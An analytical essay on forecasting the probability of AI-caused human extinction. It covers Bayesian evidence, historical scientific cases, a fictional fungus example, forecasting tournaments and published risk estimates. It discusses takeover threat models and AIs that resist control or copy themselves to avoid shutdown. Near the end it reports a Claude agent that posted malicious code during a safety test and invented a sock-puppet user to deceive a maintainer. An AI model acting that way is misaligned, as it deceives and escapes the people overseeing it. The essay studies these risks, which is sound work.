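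Barnett and colleagues have a better case against how the book treats good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares call a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could explain away a co-worker's home-made cookies the same way, as a plot to poison the office.

Under Bayes' rule, good behaviour can be weaker evidence than bad behaviour, but it can't count for nothing. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of behaving well in a test if the theory is true, and a 99% chance if a rival theory is true. Bad behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the theory, and good behaviour has a ratio of 0.96, so about 39 independent successes would cancel one failure. The behaviour of today's models can therefore support the theory only if some other behaviour would have counted against it.

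Another commenter replied that many arguments about AI have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until the systems are very capable, when it might be too late to use the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point. They distinguish between "before", when people can still correct an AI, and "after", when it could defeat them, and argue that a safety method has to work the first time it is used "after".

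Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp, because they expect many intermediate AIs that can resist control in some situations but are too weak to take over. They compare them to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. Engineers could learn from each of these AIs. This is a good reason to expect warnings, though a method that worked on every weaker system could still fail on the first one able to take over.

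Being hard to test doesn't make a claim false. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2017) compared an optimistic hypothesis, that human technology can produce a superintelligence within about a century, with a pessimistic one, that it can't. Someone could refute the pessimistic hypothesis at any time by building a superintelligence, while the optimistic one can't be refuted until the century is over. That difference is no reason to think the pessimistic hypothesis more probable.

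The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere also had to rely on theory. Their calculation was believable because other experiments had tested the physics behind it. People could come to trust a theory of how AIs acquire goals in the same way, by testing its predictions on models they can study safely.

The book's story is not much help here. Its AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. But many people who expect AI to turn out well also expect it to solve hard problems, so success in mathematics hardly makes the rest of the story more likely.

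### Effects accepted before their mechanisms

Scientists have sometimes had good evidence for an effect long before they understood it. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. About 10% of mothers died in the clinic where doctors and medical students worked, and about 4% in the one run by midwives. In 1847 a colleague of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis died of a similar illness after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying particles from corpses to the mothers, so he made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors still rejected his explanation, and the germ theory that would have supported it came later.

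In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients without cancer. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people might have genes that made them likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 that if smokers had nine times the risk, a hidden factor could explain it only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a factor, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. About 30 years later, researchers showed in detail how a chemical in smoke damages a gene that suppresses tumours.

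Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved. He cited matching coastlines, rocks and fossils as evidence, but the forces he suggested were far too weak, and most geologists rejected his theory. They accepted it in the 1960s, when magnetic patterns in the sea floor showed that the floor was spreading, although they still disagreed about what drove the movement.

In all these cases, repeated observation made up for the missing mechanism. Semmelweis had thousands of births, Doll and Hill had hundreds of patients, and geologists had matching traces on many coasts. Similar observations aren't possible for human extinction, since nobody can compare worlds that built a superintelligence with worlds that didn't. Semmelweis and the cancer researchers also had a rough mechanism. Semmelweis suspected the particles, and by 1953 scientists had caused tumours in mice by painting them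 with cigarette tar.

### Whether statistics are enough

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both statistics showing that the effect is more common when the cause is present and other evidence that a mechanism connects them. Statistics alone may reflect a hidden factor like the one Fisher proposed. Defenders of this *Russo–Williamson thesis* have since explained that it requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of every step.

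Critics reply that Semmelweis and the smoking researchers were right to draw their conclusions from statistics. The philosopher Jeremy Howick adds that reasoning from mechanisms has often misled doctors. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but they killed some patients in another way. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

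This dispute is about whether good statistics can establish a cause without a known mechanism. A claim of extinction from a new cause has no statistics on the outcome, so it depends entirely on a mechanism. The heart drugs show that an argument from mechanism can be right about an early link and still wrong about who lives. A forecaster can still give the claim a probability of 5% or 20%, since the thesis is about when scientists can treat a cause as established, but these points make 95% hard to defend.

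### Nuclear energy in 1933

Experts can also be wrong to dismiss something because they see no route to it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". This was sensible, because so few of the particles that experimenters fired at atoms hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released.

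While in London, the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would keep itself going. Szilard didn't know which element would do this. In December 1938, scientists discovered that uranium nuclei can split, and a team in Chicago ran the first chain reaction four years later.

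In 1933, Rutherford gave too much weight to the lack of a known route. The search had hardly begun, since physicists had discovered the neutron only the year before. Szilard had a kind of mechanism but not a full scenario, which was enough to make the possibility worth investigating. It would not have justified near certainty, because the mechanism needed a suitable element and nobody yet knew whether one existed.

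People remember Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be wrong, so it is a poor guide to how often such dismissals fail. Confident predictions that somebody will find a route can fail too. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Fusion powers the sun, so we know it can release energy, but nobody had built a working fusion power plant by 1975.

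### How much detail is enough

The chess argument offers a kind of mechanism, in which an agent is more capable than everyone who opposes it and has aims that conflict with theirs. Such an agent could search for people on remote islands or use up the resources they need to survive, and it would remain to prevent a recovery. This is about as detailed as saying that an asteroid's dust would block the sun for longer than any food store could last.

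A critic who demands to know which weapon the machine would use asks for too much. Naming one would hardly strengthen the argument, because a capable opponent that lost access to one weapon would look for another.

The dispute is over the premises, which have to average nearly 99% each for the conclusion to reach 95%. Researchers can test the first by studying how training shapes the goals of current models. They can partly test the third by checking whether AIs reliably help people against other AIs, and whether people could stop a hostile one from gaining the capabilities on RAND's list. The step from defeat to extinction has the least evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to see little use in keeping humans around, but that doesn't settle whether it would kill them all. Humans have had little use for most other species, and have wiped out some and left many others alive.

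## Arriving at a number and revising it

Suppose a company is breeding a fungus that digests plastic waste. A critic says there is a 95% chance that the fungus will end humanity by 2100, because a toxic strain will escape, spread around the world and kill everyone who breathes its spores. The fungus and the probabilities in this example are fictional, but a forecaster could treat a real hazard the same way.

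The claim already has an outcome, a cause, a date and a probability, so the forecaster can start with reference classes. They can exclude asteroid impacts and fallen empires, which share no cause with a fungus. Suppose the remaining classes, such as earlier inventions and diseases that reached a new host species, suggest a risk of about 1%. That figure is too rough to be the answer, but it is a useful check on an estimate based on the claim's details.

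Next, the forecaster estimates the probability of each link in the mechanism as if the earlier links had already happened, to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy.

| Link | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A toxic strain arises and escapes | 50% | The toxin does nothing to help the fungus digest plastic |
| It reaches every group of people | 20% | Some groups live where there is little plastic or where the cold stops it growing |
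| It kills the people it reaches or leaves them childless | 50% | Some people may be resistant |
| Everything people do to save themselves fails | 50% | Filters and fungicides already exist |

The chance of extinction by this route is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The forecaster then adds 2% for routes missing from the list, such as the fungus ruining crops instead of poisoning people, which brings the total to 4.5%. The 2% is the least well supported number in the sum and makes up almost half of it. But leaving it out would be worse, because that would treat the list as complete.

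Raising the estimate from 1% to 4.5% requires a likelihood ratio of about 5. The details could plausibly justify that, since few inventions can spread by themselves. Raising it to the critic's 95% requires a ratio of about 1,900. For these four links alone to give 95%, each would need a probability of about 98.7%.

### Which inputs matter

The forecaster can find the most important inputs by changing one at a time.

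| Change | Total |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.5% |
| A toxic strain is certain to escape | 7% |
| It is certain to reach every group | 14.5% |
| It is certain to kill everyone it reaches | 7% |
| Every response is certain to fail | 7% |
| Unlisted routes add 0.2% instead of 2% | 2.7% |
| Unlisted routes add 10% instead of 2% | 12.5% |

Reach matters most because it has the lowest probability and so the most room to rise. If the critic proved the other three links beyond doubt, the total would still be only 22%. Further research on the fungus should therefore start with whether its spores could survive in the remotest inhabited places.

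The choice of reference class matters for small estimates. If the best class gave 0.1% instead of 1%, the details of the case would have to supply a likelihood ratio of 47 to support 4.5%, and the forecaster should recheck whether the probabilities assigned to the links are too high. If it gave 6%, those probabilities might be too low. But reaching 95% would take a ratio of about 19,000 from the lower base rate and 300 from the higher one, so neither class comes close to supporting the critic's figure.

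A large increase would need a discovery about the weak links. Suppose biologists found the toxic strain growing on every inhabited continent and on remote islands. The first link would become certain and the second might rise to 90%, bringing the total to 24.5%. If they also found that almost nobody survived exposure, and the third link rose to 95%, the total would be about 45%. Proof that every response would fail would then raise it only to 87.5%. A cheap fungicide that cut the last link to 5% would halve the original estimate to about 2.3%.

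It helps to write such findings down in advance, because afterwards it is easy to explain away an unwelcome one.

### Scoring a forecast that nobody can mark

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with a score, commonly the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

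If people survive to 2100, a 4.5% forecast of extinction by then would get a Brier score of 0.002, and a 95% forecast would get 0.90, where lower is better. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score either forecast. Anyone who only wanted a good score would therefore say 0%, whatever they believed, though they wouldn't get the score until 2100.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes several substitutes. One is to forecast clusters of early indicators, which are events related to the long-run risk that will either happen or not within a few years. The indicators should overlap as little as possible, so that each adds information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that answers some questions of this kind, for example on losses from cybercrime. The panel also estimates the chance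 that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people.

Early indicators are useful only if they bear on the outcome, and conditional questions test this. In an example from Karger and colleagues, forecasters give a 45% chance of very fast economic growth by 2045 if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. They give 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series. To compare such questions, Karger and colleagues divide the gap between the two average forecasts by how much forecasters disagree under each condition. If the typical disagreement were 10 percentage points, the software question would score 35/10, or 3.5, and the baseball question zero.

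In the third substitute, *reciprocal scoring*, teams of accurate forecasters predict each other's median forecast. They can receive a score within days, even for a question about 2100. If the teams can't coordinate, each should do best by working out what careful people would conclude from the evidence, which is also how to make an honest forecast. Karger and colleagues accept that the teams could agree because they share a misconception.

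### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win money for persuading others. The table gives median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and its follow-up material.

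| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 9% | 20% |

The AI question counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction. Since a few thousand people survived for millennia in Tasmania, the same forecasters might have given a lower probability that everyone would die.

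Teams relied mostly on base rates where there were past events to count. For epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, most teams mentioned a rate of about 0.3% a year, which implies a chance of just over 20% by 2100. They then argued about which centuries to include and how far new technology had changed the rate. There were no past events to count for extinction by AI, so sceptical teams argued instead that the last 5,000 people would be hard to find and kill, citing uncontacted peoples and the two million inhabitants of the Sahara. Some participants may have started from other people's guesses. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%.

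Such guesses can depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. The examples given with the questions also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap. An institute staff member expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested that.

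Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions where nobody can soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

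Participants also blamed the format. They had to discuss dozens of questions in written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists weren't a neutral sample, because 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common.

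People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. That might mean the lower estimates are more accurate, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together.

### What the first results showed

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology, the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity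 to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

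These results can't show whether 1% or 6% was the better estimate of the risk of extinction, because accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of the long-run risks. Correcting the forecasts for the speed of AI progress is still reasonable, especially since participants made them before the release of ChatGPT. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.2%. In the survey, they put it at 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The specialists who answered both went from 2% to 6%. By their own answers, then, superforecasters who now accept that assumption would still put the risk at only about 1%.

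### An attempt to find the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. An AI takeover that left people numerous and well supplied would not count.

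The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor understanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

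The participants also looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group finds that an AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a stronger crux, for someone who starts at 25%. The event has a 20% chance of happening and would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two possible estimates is the one the person holds now:

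0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A good test of anyone's forecast is whether they expect to revise it in a particular direction. People who expect to be more worried next year, on average, should already be more worried today.

Much of the disagreement came from the reference classes each side started with. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the animals that died out when more intelligent humans arrived. The two groups were much closer on a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, which included AI halving the population or making most people miserable. Sceptics put the probability at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Many sceptics also thought a 1% risk of catastrophe was alarmingly high, so the two groups might agree on more policies than you would expect from their numbers.

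### What published estimates count

The best-known estimates of the risk to humanity count different things.

| Estimate | Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of experts by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2008 | 19% | Extinction before 2100 |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 | Existential catastrophe within a century |
| Survey of 2,778 AI authors by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 38–51% of them gave at least a 10% chance | AI causes extinction or an equally bad outcome |
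| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent loss of human control before 2100 |

Ord intended his 1 in 6 estimate to be right only to an order of magnitude. Most of it comes from the 1 in 10 risk he assigned to AI. The 38–51% in the survey of AI authors is a share of respondents, which varied with the wording of the question, not a probability of extinction.

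The summit's median estimate of 25% covers extinction and permanent loss of control together, so it isn't the group's estimate for extinction alone. One participant put extinction below 10% and saw permanent loss of control as the larger danger. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most participants had chosen to work on these risks, so the median probably overstates what experts in general believe.

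Some estimates from 2026 do concern extinction, including Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade. Axios also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. Both figures are far below 90%.

### Paul Christiano's change of mind

Paul Christiano long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and thought people could make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it very soon.

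*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a lecture Christiano gave in Toronto in November. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

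All these figures are for takeover, which Christiano defined as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals, decide what happens on Earth and are too powerful for people to stop. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he also discussed what it would mean if people survived. Wells's headline, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is stronger than the passages he quotes. Christiano did say that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of the audience to die, but the most likely of many causes can have a probability well below 50%.

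To turn a takeover estimate into an extinction estimate, a forecaster multiplies it by the chance that everyone dies if a takeover happens. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has put that chance at around 25%, counting deaths over the following 300 years. Multiplying this by Christiano's 50% estimate gives about a 12.5% chance of extinction, and using his 10% for the next year gives 2.5%. These results are rough, since the two men may not mean the same thing by takeover. They are also the chances that a takeover happens in the next few years and eventually leads to extinction, not that everyone dies within those years.

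Christiano's reasons mostly concern the early links. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and a recent METR finding about Anthropic. These are good reasons to expect superintelligence sooner. Christiano gave it about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down.

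In the lecture he also described a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. This is evidence that an AI may deceive people who get in its way, so it should also raise the estimate for takeover. Neither the mathematics nor the deception is much evidence about whether an AI that had taken control would go on to kill the last survivors, so a forecaster should leave Greenblatt's 25% roughly where it was.
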